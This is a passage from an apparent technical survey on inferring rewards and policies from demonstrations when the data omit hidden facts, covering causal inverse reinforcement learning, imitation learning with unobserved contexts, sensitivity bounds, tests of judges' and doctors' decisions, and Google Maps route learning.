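The criterion concerns imitability, which means that the machine can match the demonstrator's performance. Identification here means that the analyst can calculate how well a given policy would perform. Zhang and colleagues show that either can hold without the other.

Suppose acceleration affects only the distance to the next car, and that distance affects the passengers' comfort, which nobody records. A machine that accelerates as often as the driver will produce the same distances and therefore the same comfort. The analyst can be sure of this without knowing how comfortable the passengers are.

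In the opposite case, the analyst records comfort, but the driver also responds to a hidden fact that affects comfort directly. The analyst can measure how acceleration changes the distance, then how the distance changes comfort among drives with the same acceleration, and combine the two to calculate how well any policy would perform. In Zhang and colleagues' numerical example, the demonstrator scores 1 and every policy open to the machine scores 0.5, so the analyst can calculate the machine's shortfall exactly but can't find a policy that avoids it.

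### Causal inverse reinforcement learning

IRL looks for the purpose behind the actions, but this does not always solve the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the simplified tail light case. This time the log includes whether the distance was right, and the analyst knows that a right distance is good but not how good. The distance was right every time, whether the driver accelerated or held back. A standard IRL method therefore calculates that any policy would do as well as the driver. It may settle on always accelerating, which earns half a point.

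No policy that ignores the tail light could have earned more. The harm from IRL in this example is false assurance, because the analyst expects a full point and so has no reason to install a better camera.

Causal IRL corrects the calculation. The method sets up a game in which the analyst chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses a reward function from a family of candidates. The opponent picks the reward under which the policy falls furthest short of the demonstrator, and the analyst picks the policy that makes this shortfall as small as possible:

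min over π, max over r of { demonstrator's average reward − average reward under π }.

To play the game, the analyst must know how each policy would change the quantities that the reward depends on. The textbook's version therefore considers only policies that use a minimal set of inputs satisfying the criterion, meaning that the set would no longer satisfy the criterion if any input were dropped. The analyst can calculate the effects of these policies from the record. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues widened the search to every policy whose effects can be calculated from the record and the diagram together.

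This requires a correct causal diagram, a record of the quantities that the reward depends on, and a family of candidate rewards that includes the true one. The diagram is the hardest requirement to meet, because it must include every place where a hidden fact might act, and the analyst usually can't detect a missing arrow from the record. In the tail light case, a correct diagram would show that no set of inputs qualifies, so the analyst would know that the method offers no guarantee.

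When the requirements are met, causal IRL can outperform the demonstrator. Suppose accelerating is always right, but the driver mistakenly fails to do it 10 per cent of the time. Copying the driver earns an average reward of 0.9. If the analyst knows only that the reward rises with the outcome, the policy from causal IRL accelerates every time and earns 1.

But the analyst can't use the method to learn what the driver wants. The opponent's reward is the one that is worst for the machine, and it may be quite different from the driver's. Causal IRL protects the machine's performance against a family of rewards without identifying which one is the driver's.

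### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A machine that can't see a hidden fact may be able to work it out from the history so far. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) sets out three conditions for this. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout an episode, the history must eventually reveal it, and the machine must be able to recover from the mistakes it makes before then.

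Even under these conditions, a machine trained only on recordings can go badly wrong. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why with an example in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize, so every box the expert opens in the recordings contains it. A machine that has learned this pattern and must choose for itself picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. That prediction would be right if the expert had chosen the box, but it is wrong half the time when the machine chooses.

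Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact and o(t) the result of action a(t). For a history produced by the expert, the probability of θ is proportional to

P(θ) · Π π(a(t)|θ) · P(o(t)|θ,a(t)), multiplying over the steps t.

The formula for the expert's history includes the factor π(a(t)|θ) because the expert knew θ when choosing. The machine didn't, so its own actions carry no information about θ, and the correct formula for its history omits the factor. In causal inference terms, the machine's actions are interventions, and it can learn only from their effects.

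The error can make a machine more confident in a choice after that choice fails. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with five levers, one of which is best. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the machine pulls lever 3 at random and gets nothing. The probability that lever 3 is best should fall from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. If the machine treats the pull as the expert's, it instead raises the probability to 33 per cent, because the pull counts six to one in favour of lever 3 and the failure only three to one against. After a second failure on the same lever, its estimate rises to 50 per cent.

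The deluded machine got stuck on a wrong lever in two of three sample runs of twenty pulls each. The corrected machine was pulling the best lever most of the time by the end of every run.

Swamy and colleagues tested a similar game over 2,000 pulls, varying how often the expert erred and how reliable the feedback was. Copying from recordings either matched the expert or failed badly, and a small change in either setting could switch the result. When it failed, the machine kept repeating its first choice and was right in about one episode in five. Copying worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. An error-prone expert's choices are weaker evidence about the hidden fact, so the machine is less misled when it mistakes its own choices for the expert's.

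The remedy is to train the machine on histories it has produced itself. In DAgger, an established method of this kind, the machine acts and the expert then states what they would have done in the same situation. Swamy and colleagues found that a machine trained on its own histories matched the expert in the lever game whenever the feedback carried any information.

In further tests on simulated robots, the experts knew a target speed that the learner did not. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made plain copying worse, but it did not seriously harm DAgger and eventually improved DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions.

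A fixed set of recordings can't provide these corrections. If the machine opens a different box from the expert in the recording, the analyst needs to know what that expert, with the same private knowledge, would have done next. Another recording may begin with the machine's choice, but its expert may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. The analyst has to make assumptions about the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues describe how to build such assumptions into training as an open problem.

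The same danger arises when a language model treats its own earlier words as evidence of what the user knows or wants. The effect grows as the conversation leaves the user's intention more ambiguous.

Shao and colleagues later relaxed the requirement that the hidden fact stay the same, letting the expert's private information change during an episode. They show that the setting of Swamy and colleagues, and a similar one that Vuorio and colleagues studied in 2022, are special cases of theirs. They also derive a limit on how far the imitator can fall behind the expert, which Vuorio and colleagues had not done. But the history must still contain clues to the hidden fact.

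### Predictions that do not depend on the missing part of the reward

Copying the demonstrator does little to predict how people would respond to a new subsidy or a closed road. Such predictions require a reward, and even without confounding, choices determine the reward only up to the shaping terms described in the first section. In a 2021 paper on the identification of counterfactuals, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues asked which predictions are still the same for every reward that fits the observed choices.

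If the city pays Zurcher a fixed amount for every engine he replaces, this adds the same known amount to each candidate reward for replacement. The candidates therefore still differ only by shaping terms and all predict the same behaviour. The same is true if the city removes an option, provided the transitions for the remaining options and the distribution of the private shocks don't change.

A percentage subsidy, by contrast, can have different effects under rewards that predict the same behaviour without it. Suppose that, in a single decision with no future, one candidate reward gives −6 for keeping an engine and −8 for replacing it, and another gives −1 and −3. Both predict a replacement 12 per cent of the time. A fixed subsidy of 1 unit raises this to 27 per cent under both, but a subsidy of a quarter of the replacement cost raises it to 50 per cent under the first and only 22 per cent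 under the second.

Changes to the transitions also cause trouble. If p becomes p′, a candidate with shaping function Φ differs from the true reward by an extra term,

β Σ [p′(x′|x,a) − p(x′|x,a)] Φ(x′),

which no longer cancels in general. To predict what Zurcher would do on longer routes, the analyst therefore needs an anchor or some other restriction on the reward, and the prediction is only as good as that restriction.

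The analyst can also compare policies without knowing the exact reward, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies is the same under every reward that fits the behaviour. The analyst can calculate this difference by using log π(a|x) as the reward. The comparison is valid only if the transitions are unchanged and the discount factor is known.

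The meaning of the comparison depends on how the analyst interprets the demonstrator's apparent randomness. In the earlier example, doctors gave treatment B to 75 per cent of patients because of blood pressure readings that the dataset omitted. On the inferred reward, giving everyone B scores 0.27 units higher than the doctors' own policy. If the doctors' variation was error, giving everyone B is an improvement. If it came from private shocks, their policy also earned the hidden payoffs that those shocks represent, and including these makes giving everyone B 0.29 units worse.

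### A different mix of hidden facts

In the cases so far, the hidden facts have had the same distribution before and after the change. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the distribution changes. In its setting, the expert saw a context that is missing from the recorded data, but the machine has access to that context when it is deployed. The machine therefore has to infer how the expert responded to the missing context.

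Suppose a machine has a blood pressure cuff and learns from the doctors' records, in which a quarter of patients received treatment A. If a quarter of the machine's patients have low blood pressure, the only fixed rule based on blood pressure that reproduces the recorded frequencies is to give A to patients with low blood pressure and B to the rest, which is the correct rule. If half the patients in both places had low blood pressure, half the doctors' patients would have received A. The reverse rule would then fit equally well, and the machine could not determine which rule the doctors had used. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the rules that fit, which is better on average than using the worst of them.

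Now suppose the machine works in a clinic where three quarters of patients have low blood pressure. To give A to a quarter of patients, it must give A to everyone without low blood pressure and B to everyone else. It then reproduces the doctors' frequencies but gives every patient the wrong treatment.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this danger is general when the context does not affect how the recorded state evolves and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Without further information about the reward or the original mix of contexts, the machine can't rule out a policy that is the worst possible. If the reward doesn't depend on the context, every policy that reproduces the expert's frequencies of states and actions is optimal, as long as the expert's data covered every context the machine will meet. For example, if lorry drivers and car drivers want the same thing and differ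 only in how fast they can travel, a machine that matches their recorded behaviour also earns the same reward.

If the machine observes the reward while it works, it can use the expert's data as a guide without trusting it completely. In the clinic example, a machine that could see which patients recovered would soon learn that its rule was backwards. Tennenholtz and colleagues repeatedly reweight the recorded trajectories to resemble what the machine currently encounters, and prove that its policy converges to the best one. They tested the method on simulated recommendation and healthcare tasks, including one in which a robot helps a person get dressed.

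### What behaviour reveals about an agent in a new environment

Even an analyst who knows an agent's reward and sees every result may be unable to predict its choice under new conditions, because that choice depends on what the agent believes would happen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer from past behaviour. They consider an AI system that maximises a known measure of success and has learned the true effects of its decisions in its training environment.

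In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called the old and the new. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. For these patients, the new treatment always works and the old one works half the time. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure, and the analyst wants to know which treatment the AI will prefer.

The AI can predict how both treatments will work for the two fifths of patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway. These patients add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the new treatment's advantage in the overall success rate. For the other three fifths, nobody has seen how either treatment works once the second drug has improved their blood pressure. If the AI believes that only the new treatment would work for them, its estimate of the advantage rises by 0.6. If it believes that only the old one would, the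 estimate falls by 0.6. The estimate could therefore be anything from −0.4 to +0.8, so the analyst can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

The range narrows as the new conditions become more familiar. If more than two thirds of patients already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the lower end of the range would be above zero, and the analyst could be sure that the AI would not choose the old treatment.

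Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds are exact for changes of this kind. Whenever the calculation fails to rule out a decision, some set of beliefs consistent with all the past behaviour would lead the AI to take it. Watching the same behaviour for longer would not rule out any more decisions. To do that, the analyst would have to observe the AI under conditions closer to the new ones, or find out what it believes by some other means.

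These bounds assume that the AI makes no mistakes about its training environment and always acts on its beliefs. A human demonstrator may have mistaken beliefs, like the travellers who overestimate how often the café is open, and may not always act on their beliefs, so predictions about people should generally be even less certain.

### Seeing less and seeing more than the demonstrator

A machine that sees less than a human can sometimes use the human's intended action as evidence about what it can't see. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the machine should find out what the person intends to do before choosing its own action. In the tail light case, the machine could infer from a driver's foot moving towards the accelerator that the car ahead isn't slowing down. A machine that followed the driver's intention would earn the full point instead of half.

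Knowing what the human intends can be useful to the machine even if the machine doesn't always follow that intention. The textbook includes an example in which a hidden fact leads the human to the wrong choice every time, so the best policy is to do the opposite of what the human intends. A policy that uses the intention can always do at least as well as one that ignores it, but it gains nothing if the human has no relevant private information.

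A machine is no longer autonomous when it asks the human, so the textbook considers a limit on how often it may ask, such as 10 per cent of driving time. In a simulation, raising the limit brought the machine's performance closer to that of a machine that could always ask.

A machine that sees more than the demonstrator is better placed to imitate. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that copying will match the demonstrator's performance if the machine sees everything that influenced the demonstrator's choice. But copying also reproduces the demonstrator's ignorance. For example, the travellers who think the café is open nine days in ten, when it is really open three, go 73 per cent of the time, and a drink is worth about 2.2 units to them. Leaving private shocks aside, they would lose 0.24 units per day on average if a machine sent them to the café equally often, but gain 0.37 if it had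 the opening hours and sent them only when the café was open.

To do this, the machine needs the value of the drink, so recovering the reward matters more when the machine has more information than the demonstrator. An analyst who assumed the travellers had the machine's information when inferring that value would repeat the earlier mistake about the closed café, and the machine would keep sending the travellers there.

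Behaviour also can't reveal how people feel about facts they never had a chance to respond to. If the machine discovers that the café mistreats its staff, and the travellers never knew this, their past trips contain no evidence about whether they would still want to go if they knew.

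## Measuring how much could be hidden, and telling it from error

When doctors treat patients with identical records differently, either the doctors made mistakes or the record is incomplete, as in the blood pressure example. An analyst can work out how much information would have to be missing for all the choices to make sense, and the outcomes sometimes show which explanation is right.

### The smallest change that makes every choice look right

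Benac and colleagues, who trust the doctors, call their method minimum-perturbation IRL. It begins with ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which fits a single base reward r̄(x,a) to all the trajectories and so explains as much of the behaviour as the recorded state allows. The method then freezes the base reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustment:

r_n(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ κ(x,μ_k) z_n(k,a), summed over the points μ_k.

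The points μ_k are spread over the recorded states, and κ is a bell-shaped weight that equals 1 at μ_k and decreases with distance. The coefficient z_n(k,a) therefore makes action a more or less attractive near μ_k, but only in trajectory n. A penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero unless they help to explain the actions. The size of the perturbation is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, averaged over trajectories.

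The size of the adjustment is meaningful only if its form is restricted. If the hidden information entered the reward as φz, with φ free, the analyst could halve z and double φ without changing any prediction. Fixing the weights κ in advance prevents this.

Benac and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated agent crosses a square, turning left or right at certain places depending on facts drawn at the start. The method is given only the agent's position. In the cancer simulator, an expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. The intensive care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure, who each hour received a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), fluids, both or neither. In the medical tasks, they withheld some variables from the method.

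| Task | What is hidden or visible | Accuracy with base reward | Accuracy after adjustment | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one variable visible | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Month and two tissue measurements visible | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
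| Cancer | Only the month visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables visible | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors visible | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care | Only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

The navigation accuracies count only the places where paths split, since the base reward already predicted nearly every other step. The perturbation size follows the number of hidden facts rather than the number of turns they affect. In intensive care, adding variables that barely predict treatment left the perturbation size almost unchanged, while adding the remaining variables cut it by more than half. The adjustments also show where information is missing. When the method was given only the month in the cancer simulator, the base reward performed poorly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the adjustments were large near those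 months.

### What the size measures

The rise in accuracy from 63 to 89 per cent in intensive care is less informative than the size of the perturbation. The method fits each stay's coefficients to the decisions made during that stay, so the higher figure measures how well it fits those decisions, not how well it would predict new ones. With 30 points and four actions, each stay has 120 coefficients to fit about 59 hourly decisions. The penalty limits these coefficients, but accuracy ends up near 90 per cent however little information the method has.

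That size depends on the number and width of the weights κ and on the scale of the softmax rule, so it has no natural unit. Benac and colleagues hold the softmax scale fixed for this reason. An analyst can compare 5.6 with 13.7, because both come from the same setup, but can't conclude that the hospital record lacks five times as much as the navigation record.

The method also assumes that the experts chose almost optimally. If they didn't, it would make their errors look like good decisions. In intensive care, time is one of the recorded variables, so no recorded state occurs twice in a stay, and a coefficient near hour 12 can make a mistake at hour 12 look correct. The method can't distinguish hidden information from differences in taste either. An adjustment to the reward for one trajectory could represent a fact about the patient or a doctor's dislike of vasopressors, just as the two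 types of driver on the canal road could differ in knowledge or in taste.

A hidden influence may be real but not something a machine should learn from. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the Louisiana State University football team. Adding football results to the court record would make the sentences easier to predict and reduce the perturbation needed to explain them, so the method would count the results as missing information.

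Benac and colleagues suggest that a large perturbation should prompt better data collection, and that a small one supports more confidence in later uses of the data. The first suggestion is sound, but the second overlooks confounding. Suppose that in the shop whose log omits quality, every expensive item is good and every cheap one is bad. The buying rates are then 73 per cent for expensive items and 27 per cent for cheap ones, and the base reward gives price a coefficient of +2, although the true value is −1. Recording quality wouldn't reduce the perturbation, because price already predicts quality perfectly. The measure therefore can't detect the missing variable in the case where leaving it out distorts the inferred reward most.

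### How strong a hidden variable would have to be

Economists and statisticians have usually studied the narrower problem of how strong a hidden variable must be to overturn a particular estimate. Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005), who studied the effects of Catholic schools, used the recorded variables to gauge how much the hidden ones might matter. Oster (2019), whose delta came up earlier, built on this by looking at both how far an estimate moves and how much more variation the model explains when the analyst adds recorded variables.

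Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) proposed a robustness value that an analyst can compute from ordinary regression output. Suppose a hidden variable explains the same share R of the remaining variation in the treatment and in the outcome. It can bring the estimated effect to zero if R reaches the value that solves

R² / (1 − R) = t² / d,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and d is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. For t = 5 and d = 1,000, R is about 0.15. A larger sample doesn't make the estimate more robust in this sense, because t² tends to grow in proportion to d.

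These calculations measure how fragile a conclusion is, which minimum-perturbation IRL does not. The shop's 62 per cent threshold for a change of sign is the same kind of result, but calculating it required knowing how much shoppers cared about quality. The analyst would have to specify far more if the reward had thousands of parameters and the hidden facts influenced a whole sequence of choices.

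### Bounds on what a policy would achieve

An analyst can also assume a limit on the hidden influence and calculate the range of answers it allows. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, do this for the long-run average reward of a new policy. The limit is a number Γ, at least 1, such that

1/Γ ≤ odds of a given x and u / odds of a given x ≤ Γ.

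If doctors treat half of the patients with a given record, Γ = 3 means that hidden facts can move a patient's chance of treatment to anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent. In the softmax model with two actions, this shifts the difference in value between the actions by up to ln 3, or about 1.1 units, from what the recorded frequencies imply. Γ must be at least 9 to cover the doctors who treated 90 per cent of pale patients and 10 per cent of the others. No finite Γ covers doctors who always follow an unrecorded blood pressure reading.

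To see how the bounds arise for a single decision, suppose 80 per cent of the treated patients recover and the analyst wants to know how many would recover if everyone were treated. Each treated patient stands for 1/π(a|x,u) patients in the population, a number that averages 2 but could be anything from 1.33 to 4 for a given patient. If the patients who did not recover had only a 25 per cent chance of treatment, each stands for 4, and the recovery rate for everyone would be 60 per cent. If they had a 75 per cent chance, the rate would be 87 per cent. Any rate in between is also possible.

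These weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If doctors choose each of two treatments half the time and Γ is only 1.5, one patient can represent 1.5 times as many people as another after one decision, and 58 times as many after ten. Kallus and Zhou avoid this multiplication by working with the long-run frequency of each state. They assume that past actions don't affect the hidden facts, which may be permanent for each person or new at every step. This assumption is weaker than Rust's conditional independence because it allows today's hidden fact to affect tomorrow's recorded state. But it doesn't allow the hidden fact to be engine wear, because replacing the engine resets the wear.

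*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes other restrictions. Namkoong and colleagues let the hidden fact directly affect only one decision in the sequence, while Bruns-Smith allowed a new hidden fact at each decision over a limited number of steps. Hidden facts that persist across decisions are much harder to handle.

Kallus and Zhou tested their bounds on small simulated problems. In one, two actions appeared equally often in the log, but each choice was weighted three to one towards one of them, depending on a hidden fact. The bounds contained the policy's true value once Γ reached 3, as they should. The method takes the reward as known, so an analyst can use it to bound how badly a policy might do by a stated standard, but not to find out what the demonstrator's own standard was.

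The analyst also has to choose Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves this to policymakers' prior beliefs, checked where possible against bounds from another method. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) returns to the yardstick of Altonji, Elder and Taber. In a simulation of sepsis treatment that hides whether patients have diabetes, it uses the influence of the most important vital sign to stand in for that of diabetes. This is reasonable if hospitals record what matters most, but they also record what is easy to measure, and a doctor's bedside impression could outweigh any vital sign.

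Analysts can set a limit on error in the same way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes the case where the analyst keeps every reward under which the expert falls at most t short of the best policy, then chooses the policy whose worst loss over those rewards is smallest. If treatment B is better by D, the doctors who gave it to 75 per cent of patients lose D/4 on average, so D can be at most 4t. By the same reasoning, A can be better by at most 4t/3. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss gives B to exactly 75 per cent of patients and loses at most t.

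So if the doctors may have made errors, the cautious policy is to copy their treatment frequencies. But if they were responding to blood pressure, this is the policy that gave 37.5 per cent of patients the wrong treatment. Guarding against one explanation can do harm if the other is true, so evidence that distinguishes them is valuable.

### Choices that no private information could justify

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial often know things that the data omit. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a judge in Harris County, Texas, who granted a bond partly because the defendant had been in custody elsewhere, a fact missing from the county's court data. A researcher who finds a judge's decisions odd can seldom rule out that the judge had such unrecorded information. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) deals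 with this problem in bail decisions by adding a hidden variable that affects both the decision and the outcome.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, places no limit on a judge's private information and works out which decisions would still be mistakes. In the model, the judge dislikes both releasing people who then fail to appear in court and detaining people who would have appeared. The judge therefore releases a defendant when the risk of failure to appear, given everything the judge knows, is below some threshold. The threshold may depend on some recorded characteristics x₀, such as race and age, but the others, such as past failures to appear, affect the decision only because they help to predict risk.

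Whatever the judge knows, everyone released then has a risk below the threshold and everyone detained has a risk above it. Averages preserve this order. So among defendants with the same x₀,

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest failure rate in any detained group.

If the data violate this, the judge could have done better without any extra information, by releasing some people from the safer detained group and detaining some from the riskier released group.

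Nobody observes whether detained defendants would have appeared in court, but cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so comparing judges can limit how many would have failed to appear. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 8 of them fail to appear. A more lenient judge with the same mix of cases releases 95, of whom 11 fail to appear. Even if the 5 defendants the lenient judge detained would all have failed to appear, the total would be only 16 in 100. At most 8 of the stricter judge's 20 detainees, or 40 per cent, would therefore have failed to appear. If the stricter judge also releases defendants with long records, and 45 per cent of them fail to appear, then the judge is releasing a riskier group than the defendants with clean records who were detained.

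Rambachan proves that the test cannot detect error without both kinds of assumption. If every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's preferences, a separate threshold for each group can generally explain the decisions. If nothing limits what detained people might have done if released, the judge may have foreseen perfectly that all of them would fail to appear.

The data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom made at least 5,000 decisions, for a total of 243,118. To keep the groups large enough, Rambachan sorted defendants into ten levels of risk, using predictions from a model trained on other judges' cases. After correcting for the number of tests, the order was wrong for 5 to 8 of the 25 judges, depending on which characteristics their preferences could take into account. Rambachan (2024),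 the published version, also puts the share of such judges at 20 per cent or more.

The largest violations all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and most of those defendants were Black. Wherever the data were informative, the judges acted as if the gap in risk between the extremes was smaller than it was. An algorithm that decided only these extreme cases improved the worst-case estimate of social welfare by up to 20 per cent and never reduced it. One that decided all the cases could reduce it by up to 25 per cent, depending on the weight given to needless detention. For defendants in the middle, the judges' private information may well have been worth keeping.

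A violation is strong evidence of error only if the model of preferences is right. Private information here means information about whether the defendant will appear. If a judge releases a defendant with a long record because of a sick child at home, this model counts the compassion as a mistake, while the DDC model would count it as a private shock to the payoff. The model of preferences is more plausible in New York, where judges are supposed to consider only the risk of failure to appear, and Rambachan found similar results after adding new arrests to the outcome. Judges who passed the test may still have made mistakes that the bounds were too wide to reveal.

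### Expert decisions that predict outcomes

Alur and colleagues designed a test for the opposite conclusion, that experts use information an algorithm lacks. Like the earlier check that used laboratory results, it tests whether decisions are linked to outcomes among cases with the same record.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded variables are identical, or as close as possible.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count how many decisions in the resulting dataset don't match the outcomes.
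3. Repeat this many times. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert was using something outside the record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. The recorded variables were the nine inputs to a standard risk score, which leaves out information such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

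Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, only 44 were informative, because both the decisions and the outcomes had to differ within a pair. In 42 of these, the doctors admitted the patient who turned out to need it. If the doctors had no extra information, this result would be as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads 42 times in 44 tosses. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.061), so the test needs many near-duplicates.

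The same doctors were less accurate than a simple rule. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, though only about 42 per cent had one of the bad outcomes. Their decisions matched the outcomes 55 per cent of the time, while admitting everyone with a risk score above 7 would have matched them 79 per cent of the time. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the doctors had nothing to add to the rule.

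Whether the doctors were making mistakes depends on what they valued. Per 100 patients, they made about 44 needless admissions and missed fewer than one patient who needed care. The rule would make about 9 needless admissions and miss 11 patients who needed care. The doctors' decisions are better than the rule's if missing such a patient is worse than about three needless admissions, as many doctors would surely agree it is. Alur and colleagues get the same result from the pairs whatever relative weight they give the two errors.

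Alur and colleagues' main caveat is that the expert's decision must not change the outcome. Admission might change it here, since an admitted patient can receive an urgent procedure when the same patient would have recovered at home without it. They reply that a different specialist decides on the procedure, and that their outcome includes patients who return to the hospital. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The result is also relative to the nine inputs, so some of what the doctors used may have been elsewhere in the hospital's files, where a better algorithm could find it.

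### What a set of demonstrations would need

Both tests need a measured outcome that the demonstrator couldn't affect, and most demonstrations lack one. Data collectors can sometimes add one. Suppose clerks decide whether to approve forms, and each form is either sound or faulty before a clerk sees it. If the collectors audit a random sample of both approved and rejected forms, they learn which of the sampled forms were sound and don't need to infer this from the decisions of more lenient clerks.

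With enough forms whose recorded fields match, the collectors can run the test of Alur and colleagues. If the rejected form in a matching pair is more often the faulty one, the clerks noticed something that isn't in the log, and the collectors should find out what. Rambachan's test needs the clerks' identities, many decisions by each clerk, and a recorded field that should matter only as a sign of faults, such as the office that sent the form. If a clerk approves forms from one office when 20 per cent of them are faulty, and rejects forms from another when only 10 per cent are, no private knowledge can justify both choices, so the clerk has misjudged the offices or favours one of them.

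A clerk could fail Rambachan's test and still show private knowledge in the other test. An analyst inferring that clerk's reward would then have to allow for both error and hidden information. The tests can show that it is wrong to assume that clerks are perfect or that the record is complete, but they don't determine the reward.

Long tasks are harder, because each action changes what happens next. In the intensive care data, for example, a vasopressor changes the blood pressure that one would use to judge the decision to give it. Rambachan extends the theory to choices that affect the outcome, but the analyst can learn less from such data, which show only the result of the treatment given. For a robot's operator, it may be easier to test individual moments in the task. The collectors could check afterwards which of several identical-looking boxes held something fragile. If operators had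 gripped the fragile ones more gently from the first touch, they knew something that the camera didn't show.

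## Platform logs, human ratings and human-written text

Someone who plans a set of demonstrations can add an audit or an extra camera. Much of the data AI systems use to learn what people want is not planned this way: logs of what people did on platforms, ratings of AI answers, and text that people wrote for other readers. In each case, people know different things that the data doesn't record. Travellers whose routes are logged know the roads, raters know what they wanted an answer for, and writers usually know whether what they are writing is true.

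### A gate in Nottingham

The Google Maps study mentioned at the start applies IRL to a platform log. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) treat the world's roads as a decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn. They learned the reward from trips people made with the app's navigation switched on. The reward for a stretch of road depends on its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type. The largest model also has a separate adjustable number for every stretch, which accounts for the 360 million parameters.

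The main test was how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9 per cent of the time, and the fastest route with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.8 per cent. The learned reward raised this to 49.6 per cent.

One of the improvements came from a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marks as private because it has a gate. The gate is never closed, and the alternative is a long, narrow detour, so drivers use the road. The model reproduces this by assigning a large positive reward to the gated stretch, which offsets the penalty for private roads. Barnes and colleagues present this as the model correcting an error in the data, and for recommending routes it is. But drivers take the road because they know the gate is open, and the learned reward represents that knowledge as a preference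 for the gated stretch itself.

If somebody corrected the map, the penalty would disappear but the bonus would remain. The model could then send drivers out of their way to use that road until engineers retrained it. Any of the other adjustable numbers may also mix drivers' preferences with their knowledge. Drivers may avoid a street, for example, because they dislike hills or because they know it floods.

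Barnes and colleagues also trained a separate model for each region and found that each predicted less well in other regions. They attribute this to local preferences, but local knowledge or local errors in the map would produce the same drop.

### What a better match shows

Which model predicts best depends on how prediction is measured. In nine test cities, a model with only the separate numbers for each stretch of road matched 49.3 per cent of trips, while a neural network that used the recorded features matched 46.3 per cent. But the neural network assigned much higher probability on average to the routes people took, with an average negative log-likelihood of 3.6 compared with 26.7 (lower is better). IRL infers the strength of preferences from probabilities, so the neural network was the more trustworthy guide to the strength of drivers' preferences, even though it matched fewer trips.

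Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, because the recorded routes are imperfect. The app also proposes a route to anyone using navigation. A driver who follows it may prefer that route or may just trust the app, so a model trained on such trips will partly learn to reproduce the app's earlier recommendations.

The ambiguity from reward shaping does little harm here. On a road network, shaping adds a bonus to every road into a junction and an equal penalty to every road out. The two cancel on any route through the junction, so all routes between the same two places keep their ranking, even if a road closes. The danger is confounding, which a better match on ordinary trips doesn't rule out.

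Conditional independence is hard to defend within a trip. A driver towing a caravan avoids narrow lanes at every turn, and a traffic jam lasts for many turns. Barnes and colleagues used travel times based on past traffic instead of live conditions, so their model omits jams that the driver could see. If jams mostly affect roads that are normally fast, drivers may seem to dislike fast roads.

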